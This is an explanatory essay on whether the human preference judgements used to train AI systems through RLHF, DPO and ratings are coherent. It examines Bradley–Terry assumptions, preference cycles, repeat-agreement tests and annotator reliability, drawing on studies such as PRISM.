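# Testing whether the preferences used to align AI are coherent

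## How AI systems learn from judgements, and what makes judgements coherent

Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's judgements of their outputs. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, compares two answers and picks the better one, or rates a single answer. Training turns many such judgements into one numerical standard of quality and then adjusts the system to score well on it. This makes sense only if the judgements are at least roughly coherent, meaning that they fit together. For instance, the annotator would choose the same answer tomorrow, or if the question were worded differently. Researchers know how to test for coherence but rarely have the data to do so. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated and reworded questions that a test would need.

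### From a click to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of an annotator's task. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One produced neat rhyming couplets about a fish with the ocean in her heart. The other produced looser verse, with jokes about fish flakes and a three-second memory. An annotator reads the prompt and both poems and decides which is better, with no answer to look up. Developers use preference data, the recorded choices and ratings of evaluators, mostly for tasks like this, where answers can't be checked. When they can be, as with a sum or a program that must pass its tests, developers can reward correct answers automatically.

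Suppose the annotator clicks on the rhyming poem. The click becomes one row in a dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem. The row usually omits how strongly the annotator felt. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, let its early annotators grade the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert it reduced the grades to a better-or-worse signal before training.

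The standard method for the next steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it, with about 40 contractors, to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To speed up the work, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. Because a ranking puts all its items in a single order, those 36 comparisons cannot contradict one another, whatever the contractor would have chosen had the pairs come up one at a time.

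The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the goldfish pair enters the data twice with opposite choices, the two comparisons offset each other, and the scores that best fit those two rows are equal. The result is the same whether one annotator changed her mind or two annotators firmly disagreed.

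In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Annotators take no part in this stage. OpenAI used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for it, so judgements about one set of answers shaped many others that no annotator had seen. The method worked well by its own measure, as contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues note that the preferences were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers, and that the contractors had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts had wanted.

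Other methods change one step of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In rating-based training, the annotator rates one answer at a time, from 1 to 5 or with a thumb up or down, and developers train on the ratings or build pairs from them. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotator as an AI judge. Lambert reports that outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models, though the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

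RLHF and DPO both assume that a reward or utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, is a good model of what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) spells out this assumption. Such a function can represent people's choices only if those choices meet certain conditions.

### The parts of coherence

Stability over time is the simplest part of coherence. A teacher who gives an essay a B in the morning should give it a B again in the afternoon. The requirement applies only if nothing relevant has changed. Someone who changes their judgement after learning a new fact or reconsidering is not being incoherent.

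Coherent judgements also do not depend on the wording or form of the question. Wording affects a shopper who takes the yoghurt marked "95% fat-free" but leaves the same yoghurt when it is marked "5% fat". The form of the question matters if a diner chooses the soup over the salad but gives the salad a higher mark out of ten. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people's preferences can reverse between choosing and rating. Two AI developers could therefore end up with different models from the same annotators if one collects choices and the other collects ratings.

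Coherent judgements should also be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People can violate transitivity without being confused. Suppose someone compares flats two at a time and chooses whichever is better on at least two of rent, size and commute. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on commute. This person chooses A over B for its rent and commute, B over C for its rent and size, and C over A for its size and commute. They could make the same three choices next week, so stable preferences need not be transitive. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

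Judgements can be coherent without being correct. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly stable and can never produce a cycle, because answers can be ranked by length. A reward model could fit her choices almost without error and still be useless as a guide to quality. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may pass every consistency check while judging different things. A tired annotator who sometimes clicks wrongly is less coherent, but may still favour the better answers on average.

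It is often unclear what would count as a correct judgement in preference data. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Tests of coherence are useful here because they compare annotators' answers with one another and don't need an answer key.

### Four things that look alike in a dataset

Suppose a dataset contains the goldfish pair ten times, with five clicks for each poem. Quite different histories could lie behind that record.

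An annotator who prefers the rhymes may have slipped, hitting the wrong button because she was tired. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on the next. She still knows the right answer and would correct the mistake if she saw it.

Or she may have meant both clicks, judging by craft one day and by wit the next. This is real inconsistency, and it often involves what psychologists call a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same reply at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is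 a good role model. It could be read as balanced or evasive, and her score probably depended on which reading struck her at the time.

Evaluators who are each consistent may also disagree with one another. For example, five may love rhyme and five may hate it, and all ten would make the same choices again next month. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

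Finally, the annotators may have had no opinion when they clicked. The political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that many survey respondents, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers close to random. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. One PRISM annotator rated the chatbot greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

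Each case calls for a different response. More data will average out random slips. Constructed preferences call for a better question, and steady disagreement calls for a decision about whose preferences should count. Non-attitudes should probably be left out of the data. Researchers usually publish the rate of agreement between annotators, which doesn't distinguish the four cases. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the remaining 27.4% could be any mixture of the four. The rate also doesn't measure how often a contractor would give the same answer if asked again.

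Asking again does part of the sorting. In the model that Chew and colleagues borrow from survey research, an annotator's label is a sum:

*label = right answer + difficulty of the item + lasting habits of the annotator + circumstances of the moment*

When the same person judges the same item twice, only the last term changes, so repeated questions isolate it. (For matters of taste, the researchers extend the model so that each annotator has their own right answer.) Slips, constructed preferences and non-attitudes all fall into that term, so repetition separates them from steady disagreement but not from each other.

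*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes interpreting disagreement between annotators by also measuring how often each annotator gives the same answer twice. Under this scheme, annotators who repeat their own answers but differ from one another have different perspectives, while low agreement on both measures suggests an ambiguous item or careless work. To test the scheme, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no detectable relation to the agreement scores, and on one task the two researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. This small study leaves the scheme unproven.

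Ghafouri and colleagues relied on the content of the exchanges instead. They took 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely by whether the exchange gave anyone a reason to prefer anything, as a political question does but a greeting does not. This is reasonable up to a point, but it infers the annotator's state of mind from the item, so accidentally misscoring a greeting would probably count as a non-attitude.

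### Where the idea of preference came from

People expected a person's judgements to fit on one scale long before machine learning. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this expectation from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability, through Jeremy Bentham, who thought everything in life could be weighed, to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who quantified the idea. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, a single utility function represents them, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. The axioms include transitivity and completeness (the person can compare any two options). Economists also held that an observer could infer people's preferences from their choices.

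The theorem assumes a condition that economists have found ways to test. A utility function can explain a person's purchases only if they satisfy the economists' generalised axiom of revealed preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the Bradley–Terry assumption in standard RLHF is strictly stronger than this axiom.

The measuring technique came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which gave a rule for turning comparisons into positions on a scale. In its basic form, the rule applied to a single observer who compared a series of stimuli and could not answer "equal". *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the history of the model in its title. Ernst Zermelo worked it out in 1928 to rate chess players, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and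 in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice.

Machine learning combined both strands. Around 2000, researchers began to infer reward functions from observed behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained agents on a reward function fitted to the answers. Researchers began applying this method to language models in 2019.

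When AI training adopted comparisons, it left out several features of human judgement. Thurstone modelled a single observer, but AI training pools clicks from many contractors as if one person had made them. Christiano and colleagues let contractors say that two options could not be compared, but excluded those answers from the data, and many later interfaces force a choice. Reinforcement learning was developed on games and control problems, where the same move in the same position always earns the same reward. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick stress that human preferences drift, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current methods still treat them as static and uniform. Clicks also don't record the annotators' reasons, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue are what people build their preferences from.

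Above all, people came to treat the theorem's conditions as fact. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that essentially none of these conditions are true of preference data. That is probably too sweeping. Ghafouri and colleagues, who also criticize current practice, accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They think the problem lies in value-laden or ambiguous questions, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

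## What the learning methods assume about evaluators

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the Bradley–Terry model the predominant choice. It gives each answer to a prompt a score, written *r*, and turns two scores into the chance that an evaluator picks one answer over the other:

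*P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))*

The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as follows for a single comparison:

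*loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)*

If the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance, the loss is 0.105. At 50% it is 0.693, and at 10% it is 2.3.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. In one interpretation, described in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the biases vary between annotators in a particular way. Each annotator would always make the same choice, so the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the task. But the same formula also follows if the choice itself is random, as when one person might choose differently if asked again. A developer therefore can't determine from a good fit whether individual annotators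 are inconsistent or just disagree with each other.

The formula also treats every even split as a tie in quality. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) argues that a comparison can be hard because the difference between the answers is hidden, not only because they are close in quality. If one of two fluent medical answers gets a dose wrong and few annotators check doses, the annotators will split almost evenly, and the reward model will learn that the answers are about equally good. Collecting more clicks is an expensive remedy. In Xing's model, halving the attention that annotators pay to the relevant difference roughly quadruples the minimum number of clicks needed to identify the better answer.

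### Odds that multiply

Suppose evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Under Bradley–Terry, score gaps add, so odds multiply. The odds of A over C must then be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a chance of about 84.5%. If evaluators choose A over C 70% of the time, or 95%, no set of scores fits all three figures.

The model assumes only this property, the transitivity of odds. Hamilton and colleagues review a 1955 argument in which the statistician I. J. Good derived the Bradley–Terry formula from the requirement that odds multiply. They also give an equivalent condition, the product rule, which says that a cycle must be equally likely in both directions.

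The product rule allows for some cycles. If an evaluator judges each of the three pairs once, with chances of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, the choices form a cycle about 15% of the time, and the two directions are equally likely. So a single cycle in the data isn't evidence against the model, but repeated cycles in the same direction are.

### Adding an option that should not matter

The formula extends to choices among three or more answers. The chance of choosing an answer is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the answers offered. The ratio between two answers' chances therefore doesn't depend on which other answers are offered, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

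Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the formula's flaw with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If people split evenly between "dog" and "cat", the two guesses get equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it gets that score too. With all three on offer, the formula predicts that a third of people will choose each. Adding a synonym for "cat" has cut the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third, even though it adds no new pet to choose from.

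This flaw does little harm when each query has only two answers. Xu and colleagues compared two answers per query with four, using a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. GPT-4 also replaced the human annotators and was instructed to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each query had one answer from each model, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

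The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were now split among three answers, so each received roughly 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, but the researchers also prove that the reversal can happen more generally and that it also affects DPO. Splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should avoid the reversal because each comparison then involves only two answers.

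### A cycle that training hides

Suppose that evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. The first two figures require A to beat C 84.5% of the time, but it does so only 30% of the time.

The training procedure still returns scores. When evaluators judge every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how many comparisons each option wins in total. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 70 against B and 30 against C, for a total of 100. B and C also win 100 each, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that could predict 70% for the more often preferred option in each pair.

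Hamilton and colleagues point out that reversing a cycle leaves every total unchanged. Evaluators who cycle in either direction would therefore produce the same scores as evaluators who toss a coin, so a strong, regular pattern in the choices looks like indifference in the scores.

Training produces no error signal when the data break the formula. Xing notes that the fit settles on a unique best solution either way. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this solution is the closest Bradley–Terry model to the real pattern of choices, and they measured the remaining gap in a simulation. When the data followed the formula, 131,072 comparisons brought the average error in the predicted chances down to 2.8 percentage points. When the data broke the formula, the scores settled on the same target, but the error was still 6.6 points.

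A developer who saw a loss of 0.693 across a whole dataset would worry, because guessing would achieve the same loss. But real cycles would be scattered among thousands of ordinary comparisons, so the overall loss could hide them. The developer also wouldn't know that a loss of 0.611 was achievable, because finding that out requires asking evaluators to compare each pair many times.

The fit can also go wrong when the majorities contain no cycle. In an example of Xing's, A is the best of three answers, B the next best and C the worst. With one choice of the example's parameters, evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The last figure is higher because B's advantage over C is easier to notice than A's advantage over either. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200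 comparisons and B wins 128, so the fit puts B first.

When the same items are compared many times, we can measure how far real judgements depart from the formula. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two language models, the items are the models. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models, leaving out ties, and found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%. The excess is statistically clear (p = 0.008) but small. After a correction for noise, using scores lost about 0.001 bits of information per comparison. The votes also combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if no single voter has cyclic preferences.

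### Why most datasets can't reveal the problem

Most preference data have a different structure. A dataset might contain a thousand prompts, with two answers to each and one click per pair. Scoring every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would then agree with all thousand clicks, even if the annotators clicked at random. The clicks could contradict each other only if the dataset included a second judgement of the same pair or a third answer to the same prompt, and it has neither. Sun and colleagues observe that in reward modelling an answer typically appears in a single comparison. By contrast, the language models on Chatbot Arena had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

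A real reward model can't assign scores so freely, because it has to compute them from the text. This provides a partial check, since if annotators clicked at random, the reward model would predict new clicks no better than chance, and the developer would notice. But if a reward model correctly predicts, say, seven clicks in ten, the three it misses could come from slips, steady disagreement, cycles or a network that is too weak.

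Other common designs prevent contradictions from being recorded. Rankings, like those used for InstructGPT, and numerical ratings both rule out cycles because they put the answers in order. Developers also build pairs from ratings. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention a reward model trained on pairs derived from GPT-4's numerical ratings. Such pairs look like choices, but they can't form a cycle if each answer has one rating.

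| What one evaluator does | Can it reveal a changed answer? | Can it reveal a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one pair per prompt, once | No | No |
| Ranks all answers to a prompt, once | No | No |
| Rates each answer, once | No | No |
| Judges the same pair twice | Yes | No |
| Judges all three pairs among three answers, once each | No | Yes |

Developers can produce data that fit the Bradley–Terry formula even if nobody's preferences are coherent. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. For example, one language model might write all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones. The condition may fail when someone makes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, which is a natural way to collect improvements. They concede that the condition may be hard to test on real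 preference data.

### What DPO and ratings assume

DPO has no separate reward model, which might suggest that it escapes these problems. Rafailov and colleagues show why it doesn't. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and work out which reward a given language model would be the best response to. Apart from a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, that reward is:

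*r(A) = β × log(new probability of A / starting probability of A)*

Here β is the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the shared term cancels, and trains the language model directly. The researchers describe this as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in another form.

DPO therefore implies the same transitive odds and treats cycles the same way. If the 70% cycle were the only data for a prompt, the best fit would again give A, B and C equal scores. By the formula above, their probabilities would keep the same proportions as before training, so the annotators' choices would not affect which of the three the model favours. In the terms used in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO removes one approximation, relying on a reward model to judge unfamiliar answers, but keeps another, converting paired comparisons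 into single scores.

When a pair has only one judgement, the preference looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling however wide the score gap grows. Raheja and Pochhi report that DPO tends to overfit when preferences look this certain. A variant called identity preference optimization trains toward a fixed gap instead.

Training on ratings avoids the Bradley–Terry formula if the reward model learns to predict the number an annotator gave, but it requires a stable rating scale. A 4 has to mean the same on Monday as on Friday, and the same for a poem as for tax advice.

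Lee and colleagues study what happens when an annotator's rating scale shifts from prompt to prompt. Suppose an annotator gives two poems a 4 and a 3, and gives two pieces of tax advice a 3 and a 2, because tax bores her. A model trained on the raw ratings has to fit the lower scores for the tax advice. The difference between the two answers is one point for both prompts, so her boredom doesn't affect a model trained on differences. Lee and colleagues prove that taking differences removes the error from such shifts, but it can also make the estimates noisier, so raw ratings work better for some reward models.

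Subtracting one rating from another corrects for a shift in an annotator's standards only if the shift affects both answers to a prompt equally. It doesn't work if the annotator becomes stricter between rating the first answer and the second. The usual squared-error training also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which annotators may not intend. Labels such as a thumb up or down avoid the assumption of equal steps, but they require a stable line between good and bad.

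### When a reward can represent a majority

Bradley–Terry requires rewards to match the exact percentage of evaluators who prefer one answer to another, which is arguably too strict. A much weaker requirement is that if more than half of the evaluators prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward, by any margin. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any set of three or more answers to a prompt with no tied pairs, rewards that meet this requirement exist if and only if there is no majority cycle, that is, no loop of answers in which a majority prefers each one to the next.

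A majority cycle rules out such a reward because each answer in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, the majorities rank the answers in a single order, and numbering them in that order gives the scores. Liu and colleagues also show that any majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three answers is enough to detect one.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each evaluator's own preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking, so all the cycles in their theorem come from pooling different people's preferences. They prove that, under assumptions about how widely opinions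 vary, such cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows.

The theorem addresses whether a suitable reward exists, but it does not show that training will find one. Xing's example has no majority cycle, so scores that rank A above B and B above C would match the majority preference on every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B first.

### Is the order of the scores enough?

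Sun and colleagues defend reward models against the criticism that their assumptions are too strong. They argue that a reward model is used to pick out good answers, so it only has to rank answers correctly. Its predicted percentages hardly matter, and any change to the scores that preserves the order is harmless. They call correct ranking "order consistency" and show that a simpler method can achieve it. This method labels each answer "won" or "lost", trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's output as the score.

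The argument works well for best-of-n, where a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for RLHF with a penalty. In the solution given by Rafailov and colleagues, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a score gap of one point makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, while a gap of three points makes it 20 times as likely. The order is the same in both cases, but the trained models would behave quite differently.

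Even best-of-n requires the answers to have a correct order. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has a true value, and that annotators pick the better answer at least half the time, and more reliably as the gap in value grows. This is much looser than Bradley–Terry. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry requires exactly 84.5%. Annotators can also change their answers on close calls without doing lasting damage, provided that they favour the better answer on average and the developer collects enough data.

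It rules out both the 70% cycle, which has no correct order, and Xing's example, in which A should beat C at least 88% of the time but does so only 60% of the time. In Xing's example, the classifier would make the same mistake as Bradley–Terry, because it scores an answer by how often it wins, and B wins most often.

Order consistency therefore requires transitivity in repeated choices, but not exact percentages or perfect repetition. At a minimum, the choices must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. The order must also stay the same when the developer asks the question differently. If annotators favour A when they choose between answers but B when they rate them, the two forms of the question produce different orders, and a reward model can match only one of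 them.

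## Asking the same question twice

In a repeat test, researchers ask the same evaluator a question twice and check whether the answer changes. The share of answers that stay the same is the evaluator's repeat agreement, or intra-annotator agreement. All the learning methods need fairly stable judgements, and repeating questions is the most direct way to check stability. But the result depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

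### Running a repeat test

Repeating a random sample of items estimates how consistent annotators are across the whole dataset, while repeating only the hard items makes them look less consistent than they usually are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a random 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This many repeats is usually enough to spot someone who clicks at random, but not to rank annotators. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from 55% to 95% by chance.

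An annotator who sees a question again too soon may remember her first answer and copy it, but if the repeat comes too late, she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 other items in between, and preferably waiting for another session. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most researchers repeat items within a single session. They also describe two earlier experiments that varied the interval. In one, annotators matched the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, with gaps of one week to one month. In the other, they gave ratings, with gaps of a few minutes to a few days. Annotators became less consistent as the gap grew in both experiments, so a figure for repeat agreement is hard to interpret without the interval.

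When annotators choose between two answers, the repeated question should swap the answers' positions. If the layout stays the same, an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent. Swapping the positions reveals that she picks a different answer each time.

Researchers then have to decide how to count. Raw agreement can flatter an annotator when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose she marks 80% of comments as harmless on both occasions, but picks them at random each time. She will still match herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

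*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If this annotator matched herself 74.4% of the time, her kappa would be 0.20. For a choice between two answers in random positions, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 74.4% gives a kappa of 0.49.

### From agreement to an error rate

Repeat agreement understates how reliable a single click is, because a changed answer needs only one slip in two attempts. Suppose an annotator has a settled preference between two answers, and each time she clicks the wrong one with probability *e*, independently of the other time. Her two clicks match if both are right or both are wrong:

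*agreement = (1 − e)² + e²*

Solving for *e* gives:

*e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2*

Agreement of 74.4% therefore implies an error rate of about 15%. At 90% agreement the error rate is about 5%, and at 50% the clicks carry no information.

The error rate also limits how well any reward model can predict the annotator's clicks. A model that knew her settled preferences perfectly would predict 85% of her clicks, missing only the 15% that were slips, whereas repeating her own earlier answers would predict 74.4%. This is why people's consistency with themselves is a useful yardstick. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict the judgements of 530 real people while playing their part, and its accuracy was far below the people's own self-consistency.

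The conversion assumes that an annotator's errors are independent and that every item is equally error-prone. Both assumptions often fail. If annotators remember their first answers, their errors are not independent, and the true error rate is higher than the formula suggests. Error rates can also vary between items. If an annotator has firm preferences on half the items and clicks at random on the rest, she always repeats her answer on the firm items and does so half the time on the others. Her repeat agreement is 75%, almost the same as before, but half of her clicks now carry no information about her preferences, and her average error rate is 25%.

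Asking a third time would not separate these two cases. With two options, three answers either all match or split two to one, so the share of items where all three match can be calculated from how often pairs of answers agree. Researchers instead have to check whether the changed answers cluster on certain items.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

The 74.4% figure comes from an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. It is how often they gave the same answer when marking text as offensive or not. Across all four language tasks, they repeated their label 74.2% of the time. Agreement was highest (80.5%) for deciding whether an expression refers to something and lowest (69.2%) for judging whether a text is positive, negative or objective. The error formula applies only to the two tasks with two labels. *Temporal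 and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on hate speech labels, which found 74.5% agreement over a similar period.

A few careless annotators don't explain the result. Individual scores ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and with 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The choice of items matters more, because the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 74.2% applies to hard cases. On the other hand, 14 of the 30 people who started didn't finish, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

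Annotators matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, and two different annotators gave an item the same label 66.7% of the time. The two figures would be equal if annotators all held the same views and differed only through slips. Since the gap is only 7.5 points, most of the disagreement between annotators on these items could come from people who don't reliably agree with themselves. Both kinds of agreement look weaker still when measured by kappa, which is 0.23 for annotators with themselves and 0.04 for annotators with each other.

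Abercrombie and colleagues' scheme for interpreting disagreement forms a grid. The percentages are the shares of items in each cell.

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators repeat their own labels | Different perspectives on a subjective item (14.5%) | Straightforward item (40.0%) |
| Annotators change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or a shift in values (9.0%) |

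If it worked, the grid would show a developer which disagreements to preserve and which items to fix, but the agreement scores did not match the classes that two researchers assigned after reading the items (p = 0.26). The researchers had predicted that judging offence and sentiment would be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks. However, annotators agreed more, both with themselves and with each other, on offence than on whether one sentence follows from another.

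This was a weak test of the idea behind the grid, which may still be right. The two researchers sometimes disagreed over the classes, and each item's repeat agreement was based on only 16 people. With so few people, chance alone would shift an item's agreement by about 11 points, compared with an actual spread of 16 points across items. Many items probably landed in their cell by chance.

### Repeating a preference between two AI answers

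*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test in which people compared chatbot replies rather than labelling comments as offensive. Participants took queries from their own ChatGPT history and compared two replies to each, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could call either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or say that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

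By the formula above, that is an error rate of 20%. This may be slightly too high, because someone who moved from a preference to "about the same" counted as having changed sides. The pairs should have been fairly easy to tell apart, since the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

People repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called a reply much better, but only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. It makes sense that weak preferences are less stable, but with so few repeats, a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers still acted on it by dropping the slight preferences, which left 291 pairs for training and testing their reward model. If the pattern holds, Anthropic discarded useful information when it reduced its annotators' graded preferences to better or worse, because the grades would have shown which choices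 were least reliable.

### Non-attitudes and the PRISM ratings

Converse's explanation for unstable answers is more radical than slips or weak preferences. He argued that some respondents have "non-attitudes", meaning they have no real opinion for the question to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues review later evidence for this. When surveys add a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers shifts dramatically. Answers from people without a real opinion don't predict their behavior or fit their answers to related questions. Well-informed people also give such answers on matters they have never considered.

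Ghafouri and colleagues treat repeat agreement near 50% on a choice between two options as a likely sign of non-attitudes. But a repeat test can't distinguish an annotator who has no opinion from one who reads both answers carefully and finds them equally good. If the interface forces a choice, the second annotator will also pick each answer about half the time. Equal scores would represent her opinion correctly.

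Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to look for non-attitudes in AI training data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and scored the replies by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. Up to four models replied to each opening prompt. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation and gave two replies to each later message. PRISM was not built for repeat tests, so it contains repeats only where someone happened to score the same exchange more than once.

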